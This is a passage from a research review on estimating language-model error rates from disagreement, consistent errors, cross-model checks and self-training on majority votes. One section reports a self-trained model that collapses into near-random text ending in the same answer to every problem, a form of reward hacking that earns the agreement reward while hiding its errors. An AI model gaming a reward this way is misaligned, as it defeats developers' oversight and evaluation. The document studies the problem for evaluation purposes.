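Valentin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can replace an answer key for ranking models. They ranked the 16 models by the share of exercises with any error and again by the share with any disagreement. The two rankings had correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

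However, the floor depends on how often programs disagree, not on how many exercises have a disagreement. Computed from the published figures, the rank correlation between the models' average error and average disagreement is only 0.57 on MBPP and 0.88 on HumanEval. On MBPP, for example, DeepSeek-Coder R1 had the lowest average error, at 22.9%, but its programs disagreed almost twice as often as those of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had an error rate of 26.9%. Ranking these two models by their floors would put them in the wrong order.

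All of these figures come from short Python exercises, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for harder tasks or other programming languages.

### Wrong answers that survive rewording

Newer models show a similar pattern on financial questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions. Three-quarters came from professional exams for investment analysts. The rest came from a data set called FinQA and required calculations from financial tables.

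Another model altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and wrote three variants for each type of change. A third model checked the variants. The researchers scored the consistency of each set of four answers (one to the original question and three to its variants) from 0 to 1, and counted a set as consistent if it scored at least 0.8.

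| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent sets | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent sets | 1,577 | 801 |

Of the 2,014 wrong original answers, 1,213 (60%) were in consistent sets. Inconsistency was still a useful warning, since the original answer was wrong in 34% of the inconsistent sets and only 6% of the consistent ones. Most of the errors were in consistent sets because nine-tenths of all sets were consistent.

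The scoring formula makes it almost inevitable that the result hardly depends on the threshold of 0.8, though Zhang and colleagues report this as a sign that the result is robust. With four answers, a set scores 1 if they all match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible score in between. Any threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore selects the same sets, apart from any that the researchers scored differently.

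They also report that the model gave identical wrong answers to every variant in 77.7% of the 1,213 sets. This is hard to reconcile with their scores, which imply that about 96% of those sets were perfectly consistent. The mismatch may arise because the score treats some differently written answers as equal. For example, all 136 of the consistent but wrong sets with reordered options counted as identical, but none of the 67 with added irrelevant text did.

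The share of errors in consistent sets varied with the type of question, from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on FinQA. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to these figures, because a model that repeatedly gives the right answer to a question would then count as consistently wrong. The researchers also ran six combinations of models, so each question appears in about 29 sets on average, and a single misconception can account for dozens of the 2,014 errors.

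Cho and colleagues had answer keys for the original questions in their study of three older models, which lets us see what a single consistency relation misses. The four possible results occurred at these rates, averaged over the 36 relations:

| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | About 53% of tests | About 11% |
| Original answer wrong | About 27% | About 10% |

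The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation held anyway. The 11% in the top right corner are cases where the check may have found an error that the key could not, because the key covers only the original question and the wrong answer may have been to the altered one. (Some of these violations were false alarms.)

As with the generated programs, the check missed a larger share of the better model's errors. The relation held in about 81% of the tests in which GPT-4's original answer was wrong, compared with 72% for Hermes 2, the weakest of the three.

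The 27% probably overstates real errors. When the task was to name the relation between two things, 87% of original answers didn't match the answer key, largely because the key lists only one answer where several may be correct. Each test also checks only one relation, so a wrong answer that passes one test may fail another.

### Wrong answers that survive repeated sampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer but errors that repeat do not. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more. They called the error consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

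This result means that a lower bound on the error rate based on repeated sampling can fall faster than the error rate itself. Suppose a small model makes 10 consistent and 30 inconsistent errors on 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The error rate halves, from 40% to 20%, but the number of errors that repeated sampling can detect falls by two-thirds, from 30 to 10.

An error counts as consistent only if all 15 samples repeat it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match only 46% of the time, so the error will count as inconsistent more often than not. On the other hand, the researchers never reworded the questions, and the model might not have repeated some of the errors they counted as consistent if they had.

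Tan and colleagues also tested *semantic entropy*, a popular error-detection method that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning between samples. They calculated the chance that a wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 on consistent ones. The score for consistent errors was worse than guessing because these errors show no variation, whereas right answers sometimes do.

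A larger experiment shows that agreement can be misleading on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave its most common answer, so its error rate was at least 11% by the largest-group rule. But the most common answer was wrong in 52% of cases.

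GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent, agreeing 82% of the time, which gives a higher minimum error rate of 18%. Its most common answer was wrong slightly less often, in 48% of cases. The model with the lower minimum was therefore no more accurate. The course participants had not recorded which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. Both models were right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent.

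The floor came closer to the true error rate on AIME, a mathematics competition in which the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1's samples agreed 46% of the time, so the floor was 54%, and the most common answer was wrong in 83% of cases. With a thousand possible answers, a model that can't solve the problem is less likely to give the same wrong one repeatedly.

Some of the agreement among sampled answers on GPQA came from the position of the options rather than the content of the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test in which Ding shuffled the options, and the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. Sampling a question 50 times with the options in the same order can't expose this position bias, but reordering them can.

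The paper finds that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. If this is generally true, lower bounds based on repeated sampling will miss an even larger share of reasoning models' errors.

### A bias towards "yes"

Contradictions sometimes reveal most of the error, but this can be a sign that a model is failing crudely. Gorbett and colleagues calculated how much of the false agreement between 15 open-weight models they could prove with their lower bound, using the pairs in which both models accepted both claims.

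They did this for the models' text answers and for classifiers that read the models' activations. The ranges below cover two types of classifier and the two corresponding ways of removing the bias.

| | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one sentence follows from another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text answers without the bias | 78% | 33–36% | 30–32% | 37–45% |
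| Classifiers trained on both claims | 48–77% | 5–37% | 21–39% | 34–37% |
| Classifiers trained on one claim | 81–98% | 20–62% | 46–60% | 32–59% |

The shares in the first row are high because many of the models tended to say "yes" whatever the claim. A model that says "yes" to everything contradicts itself on every pair, so the minimum misses none of its errors.

A model's answer normally counted as "yes" when the model gave "yes" a probability above 50%. To remove the bias, the researchers moved this threshold until the model accepted the same share of claims as the classifier. The models then contradicted themselves less, and more of the remaining false agreement came from flips.

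The floor also misses false agreement when only one model flips the pair. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the floor accounted for 30% of their false agreement after one of the adjustments. Both models flipped the pair in another 27%, and in the remaining 43%, one model accepted both claims while the other flipped them. A tester can see that the first model has contradicted itself, but not that the second is wrong too.

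Classifiers contradict themselves less partly because the researchers trained them on the correct answers to both claims of each pair, which teaches them to give opposite answers. When such a classifier is wrong, it therefore tends to be wrong about both claims. In the worst case, on questions about a passage, contradictions proved only 5% of the false agreement, and in 73% of it both classifiers had judged both claims wrongly. Classifiers trained on only one claim from each pair mostly contradicted themselves more, so contradictions usually proved a larger share of their false agreement.

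### Comparing the measurements

These studies count different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | What it counts | How it looked for inconsistency | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues | Program outputs | Comparing pairs drawn from ten programs | 24 of 30 percentage points of error on MBPP, 8 of 10.5 on HumanEval |
| Valentin and colleagues | Exercises with at least one error | Any disagreement in those comparisons | 31% on MBPP, 34% on HumanEval |
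| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong original answers, counted once per set | Three altered versions of the question | 60% |
| Cho and colleagues | Tests with a wrong original answer | One consistency relation | About 73% |
| Tan and colleagues | Wrongly answered questions | 15 more samples | A number that stayed level or rose with model size |
| Ding | Cases where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed | 50 samples | 48% of these cases were wrong |
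| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that two models both accept | Both models accepting both claims | 2–29% for text answers, 22–70% without the bias, 23–95% for classifiers trained on both claims |

The first two rows describe the same programs. On MBPP, the minimum missed about 80% of the error, but the check missed only 31% of the exercises that had an error.

The 60% from the finance questions is the share of wrong answers that were consistent, while the 48% from GPQA is the share of consistent answers that were wrong, so the two are not directly comparable. The finance figure that corresponds to Ding's 48% is 6%. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions, whereas the newer models were wrong on about 9% of the finance sets, so their agreement was much better evidence of a right answer.

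### Whether a second model exposes consistent errors

Asking a different model can reveal a mistake that the first model repeats every time. How much this helps depends on how often the second model makes the same mistake.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They used this difference between models to improve a classifier that detects errors from a model's activations, by adding a second classifier that reads another model's activations as it processes the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on science questions, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. However, training these classifiers requires an answer key.

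*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a related method that needs no answer key. It uses a second model to measure how improbable each word of the first model's answer is. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability.

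On MMLU, the general knowledge test, this signal scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The two models could be about the same size. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty worked better. A low probability doesn't prove an error, so the method can help a tester find answers that may be wrong, but it can't raise the lower bound on the error rate.

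Zhang and colleagues are much less optimistic. They compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 sets that both had answered. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of them, about 3.5 times the 45 expected by chance. But the calculation seems to compare consistent errors with an expected count for errors of all kinds. A count of 45 corresponds to each model being wrong on about 10% of the sets, which is roughly the rate for all errors. The two models shared 282 errors of all kinds, over six times the expected number.

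If consistent errors were as common in these sets as in the whole study, each model would have made about 220 of them and shared roughly 70% with the other model. Comparing the two models' answers could then expose the remaining 30% or so, and perhaps more if the models sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same question.

Ding ran a smaller check with three Claude models and found that the two smaller models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

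Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose the second model from a different family, such as Llama instead of Qwen. Suppose two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. They both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula gives a shared error rate of 9.8% with the first correlation and 8.2% with the second. With no correlation, the rate would still be 4%. Using models from different families therefore makes only a modest difference unless it also brings in a more accurate model.

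The measured difference was smaller still. False agreement with that classifier was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with the other type it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

A second model was still useful. On average, disagreement between the two classifiers in a pair exposed about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one had accepted. That percentage is out of all the false claims it accepted, including those that a contradiction would have exposed anyway.

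These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an overlap can be small and still exceed chance. For example, if Llama 3.1 70B made consistent errors on 5% of all questions, chance alone would give an overlap of at most 5% with Qwen's consistent errors, and the measured 9.6% would be about twice that.

Question format probably matters too. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and required the two models to give the same wrong answer. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, models could only accept or reject a claim, so any two that were both wrong automatically agreed. Multiple-choice questions fall in between.

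Another likely reason is the models' relative ability. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and may have correctly answered many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closer in ability and answered most of the finance questions correctly, so their remaining errors may have been concentrated on questions that mislead both models or have a faulty answer key. Gorbett and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which more capable models made more correlated errors.

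Researchers would need to give the same pairs of models the same questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form to separate these explanations. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing a second model by measuring its accuracy and the errors it shares with the first, on questions like those it will have to answer, instead of relying on its model family.

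## What a changing violation rate shows during self-training

Training can change the gap between a model's error floor and its true error rate. This matters most in *self-training*, in which a model learns from outputs it produced or selected itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a common version of this method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, a program treated the most common answer as correct, and training made the model more likely to give that answer.

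Self-training needs no answer key, so developers can use it on unlabeled questions, but then they can't measure whether the model is getting better or worse at them. They can still give every version of the model the same probe set and check whether each version's answers are consistent with one another. This gives a violation rate and an error floor for each version, but a change in the floor doesn't necessarily mean that the model's error rate moved in the same direction.

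### The floor and the error rate can move in opposite directions

For complement pairs, e = v/2 + f, where f is the share of pairs that the model flips. Between an earlier version 1 and a later version 2, the error rate therefore changes by

e₂ − e₁ = (v₂ − v₁)/2 + (f₂ − f₁)

The first term is the change in the floor. The tester can't see the second term, which can be larger and have the opposite sign. Here are two possible results of training the same model:

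| | Violation rate (v) | Floor (v/2) | Flipped pairs (f) | Error rate (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| After training that corrects flips | 16% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| After training that creates flips | 2% | 1% | 30% | 31% |

If the model corrects one answer in a flipped pair, the pair becomes a contradiction, so the violation rate rises while the error rate falls. With 100 pairs, the second row could result from five such corrections and one fully correct pair that became contradictory. In the third row, the model might have turned eight contradictions into flips and also flipped five correct pairs. The floor on its error rate would then fall to a fifth of its earlier value, even though the model makes 18 more mistakes in 200 answers.

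The two violation rates alone barely constrain how much the error rate changed. With v at 10%, the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and with v at 16%, anywhere from 8% to 92%. The error rate could therefore have fallen or risen by up to 87 percentage points.

### What does prove a decline

To prove that the later version is worse, the tester needs an upper limit on the earlier version's error rate. A small labelled sample can provide one, but the probes only give lower limits.

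Suppose the probe set has 1,000 complement pairs. Before training, the tester picks 200 pairs at random, checks one randomly chosen answer from each against an answer key, and finds 4 mistakes. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate is 5.0%. After training, the model contradicts itself on 160 of the 1,000 pairs, so at least 160 of its 2,000 answers, or 8%, are wrong. If the 5.0% limit holds, the error rate on these questions has risen by at least three percentage points. Only that limit is uncertain, and it falls below the true initial error rate in at most 2.5% of random samples.

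For the larger population of similar questions, the lower limit on v is 13.8%, which gives a floor of 6.9%. This is still above 5.0%, and both limits hold at least 95% of the time.

The test works best for an accurate model that starts to contradict itself. If the earlier error rate was 22%, the later version would have to contradict itself on more than 44% of pairs before the test could detect a decline in accuracy. The test would not detect the table's rise in error rate from 22% to 31%, because the floor fell to 1%.

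A simpler alarm needs no labels. Much like Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms for graders, it goes off if the floor exceeds the error rate the user has decided to tolerate. If the user tolerates 5%, a floor of 6.9% shows that the later version is unacceptable, though not that it is worse than the earlier one.

Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 versions and each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 50%. Dividing the 2.5% by 20 before calculating each limit keeps the total risk at or below 2.5%. In the example, this lowers the floor for the larger population from 6.9% to a little over 6%.

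The tester can also compare the two versions with each other. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the error rate can't change by more than the share D of answers that changed:

|e₂ − e₁| ≤ D

If the later version changed its answers to only 3% of the questions, its error rate on the full set rose by at most three percentage points. This limits how much accuracy could have fallen, without requiring an answer key, but it doesn't show whether accuracy fell at all.

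### Why rewarding agreement hides errors

Training on majority votes removes contradictions whether the majority answer is right or wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calculates that a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Actual training steps move the odds in the same direction, but by less.

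Suppose a model gives the majority answer to a yes/no question 60% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds by four. The odds go from 1.5 to 6 and then to 24:

| | Before training | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples giving the majority answer | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Error floor | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| Error rate if the majority is right | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| Error rate if the majority is wrong | 60% | 86% | 96% |

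The floor falls in the same way whether the majority answer is right or wrong. The fall reflects a real improvement if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the gap between the floor and the true error rate grows from 20 to 92 percentage points. The paper proves that an answer's probability approaches 100% if it keeps its majority and each update makes it more likely.

Training can also penalize each sample that disagrees with the majority much more than it rewards each sample that agrees. Many of these experiments score a sample by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If nine samples out of ten agree, each of the nine scores 0.33 and the tenth scores −3, even if it is the only correct answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this imbalance grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%.

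A wrong answer rarely changes once the model has settled on it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as settled when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled questions later switched to another answer. When two options start with similar probabilities, chance differences between the first few samples can decide which one the model settles on.

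Errors can also become more consistent without any reward for agreement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing their weights. Reasoning made both more accurate. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it also raised from 38% to 51% the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Testers comparing model versions should therefore keep the reasoning settings the same.

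### Accuracy can improve while the gap widens

Experiments on majority-vote training often report both the average reward and the accuracy. The reward is the share of samples that match the most common answer, so the largest-group rule gives a floor of 1 minus the reward. The error rate is 1 minus the accuracy. The gap is therefore

(1 − accuracy) − (1 − reward) = reward − accuracy

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this difference during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, twice on the same problems, once with majority votes and once with an answer key. The difference grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority votes but stayed at 9 to 10 with the answer key.

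Training on majority votes still raised the accuracy of the model's single answers on MATH-500 by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from training with an answer key. The accuracy of its majority answer over 64 samples rose much less, from 74.7% to 77.2%, while the model trained with the key reached 84.5%. Most of the gain came from the model giving its majority answer more often.

Wrong votes did less damage than one might expect because each training step combines many problems. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors on unrelated problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction, but when they chose the same share by a rule based on response length,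 the update's cosine with the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Self-training is therefore least likely to average away shared misconceptions, which a probe set can also easily miss.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards can become less accurate while the model improves. Suppose four of ten samples give the same wrong answer and the other six give different wrong answers. The program wrongly rewards the four but correctly withholds the reward from the six, so 60% of its rewards are right. If all ten samples converge on the same wrong answer, none of its rewards are right. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of problems with a correct majority stayed near 70%. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 53.5% to 65.1%.

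Average accuracy can rise during self-training even as the model gets worse on many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each MATH-500 problem as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on majority votes. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems. Only 0.2% went from unsolved to solved, so nearly all of the gain came from problems the model could already solve some of the time. Losses were much rarer for the stronger Qwen3-4B, which got worse on only 0.8% of the problems.

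Removing contradictions from training labels can also work well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label their own training data. Their method looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and fixes contradictions, such as preferring response A to B and also B to A. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions.

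The method did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have inferred. In a test with blog posts, five people guessed which of two posts a man had written. Their labels had a violation rate of zero but an error rate of 40%. The models trained on labels they had generated themselves had an error rate of about 20% on the same task.

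### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on other tests as before training, and on two of the sets it matched a model trained with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and later collapsed, just as agreement between samples jumped.

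The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, which depends on agreement between samples. A tester who only repeated each question would find almost no contradictions and calculate a lower bound near zero for the error rate.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it. Training for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

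*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. With N training problems, the model moves towards each problem's own majority answer at a rate proportional to 1/N, but a shared answer grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With few problems, the model can therefore settle on a separate answer to each before a shared one takes over. The paper also finds that learning on one problem helps with others, which opposes this effect, so more data doesn't always cause collapse.

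*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a model on 32 problems whose initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the samples were close to full agreement and none of the majority answers was right, yet the model had improved on two mathematics competitions outside the training set. On the training problems, the lower bound would have approached zero as the error rate approached 100%, and neither figure would have reflected the improvement on the competitions.

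### Held-back probes, new relations and fresh labels

Testers often hold some probes back from training so that the model isn't directly trained to answer them consistently. If a model contradicts itself on 2% of the probes used in training but 12% of similar held-back ones, much of its consistency doesn't extend to new questions. The held-back probes also give a valid lower bound on the error rate for their own questions. But a low violation rate on them sets no useful upper bound, because a tendency to give consistent answers, right or wrong, can carry over to new questions. The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment gave its standard answer to new questions too. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found few contradictions on held-out pairs after training classifiers on both claims of other pairs.

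New consistency relations can expose errors that the old ones miss. For example, a tester could ask how many apples Anna has if she starts with 12 and buys 5, then ask again with 6 instead of 5. The correct answers must differ, so a model that gives the same answer to everything would violate this relation on every pair of questions, and the lower bound on its error rate would be 50%.

To compare versions, the tester also has to run the new probes on a saved copy of the earlier model. Otherwise, an increase in the lower bound on the error rate might only mean that the new probes are better at finding errors.

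A fall in how often the majority answers change can warn of declining accuracy. Lin and colleagues tracked the *flip rate*, which they define as the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, and found that it fell before accuracy visibly dropped. In the Llama experiment, among the problems that ended badly, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the majority answers were still changing, but in only 3.3% once they had stopped. A falling flip rate doesn't prove decline, because it also falls when a model settles on the right answers.

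The tester needs labels to tell which has happened, but only for the answers that changed. Suppose 120 of 2,000 yes/no answers changed, 75 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. The later version then makes 30 more mistakes, so its error rate on this probe set is 1.5 percentage points higher. If too many answers changed to check them all, the tester can check a random sample of them and estimate the difference in error rate with a confidence interval.

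Shafayat and colleagues showed that developers can also use a small labelled set to decide when to stop training. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and chose the version that did best on them. That version was close to the best on the other tests. Because they used those problems to choose it, its score on them would slightly overstate its accuracy, and a fair measurement of its error rate needs a fresh sample.

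Labels are most useful before the model has settled on an answer. Hwang and colleagues can estimate in advance which questions may still have an uncertain outcome, and they suggest labeling those. Their calculation predicted the results for small models choosing among ten options, but they haven't tested it on long reasoning or open-ended answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes using the training step at which a model collapses to judge how well it would respond to training with an answer key. The paper describes this measure as label-free, but it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and calculating that percentage requires correct answers.

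For some tasks, an outside check can replace human labels. In *JURY-RL*, a formal proof checker determines whether the majority answer is rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote. It finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so outside checks matter most on hard questions. A reliable check can prove that an answer is wrong even when the model gives it every time.

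Pan and colleagues instead trained the model to check its own answers. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.1% to 69.0%, but the model learned to check from majority votes, so an answer that passes the check may still be wrong.

Developers can also reward accuracy and agreement together. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) did this for a model that answers questions using retrieved documents, and the model became more consistent and more accurate. The researchers could measure the gain in accuracy only because they had correct answers to compare with.
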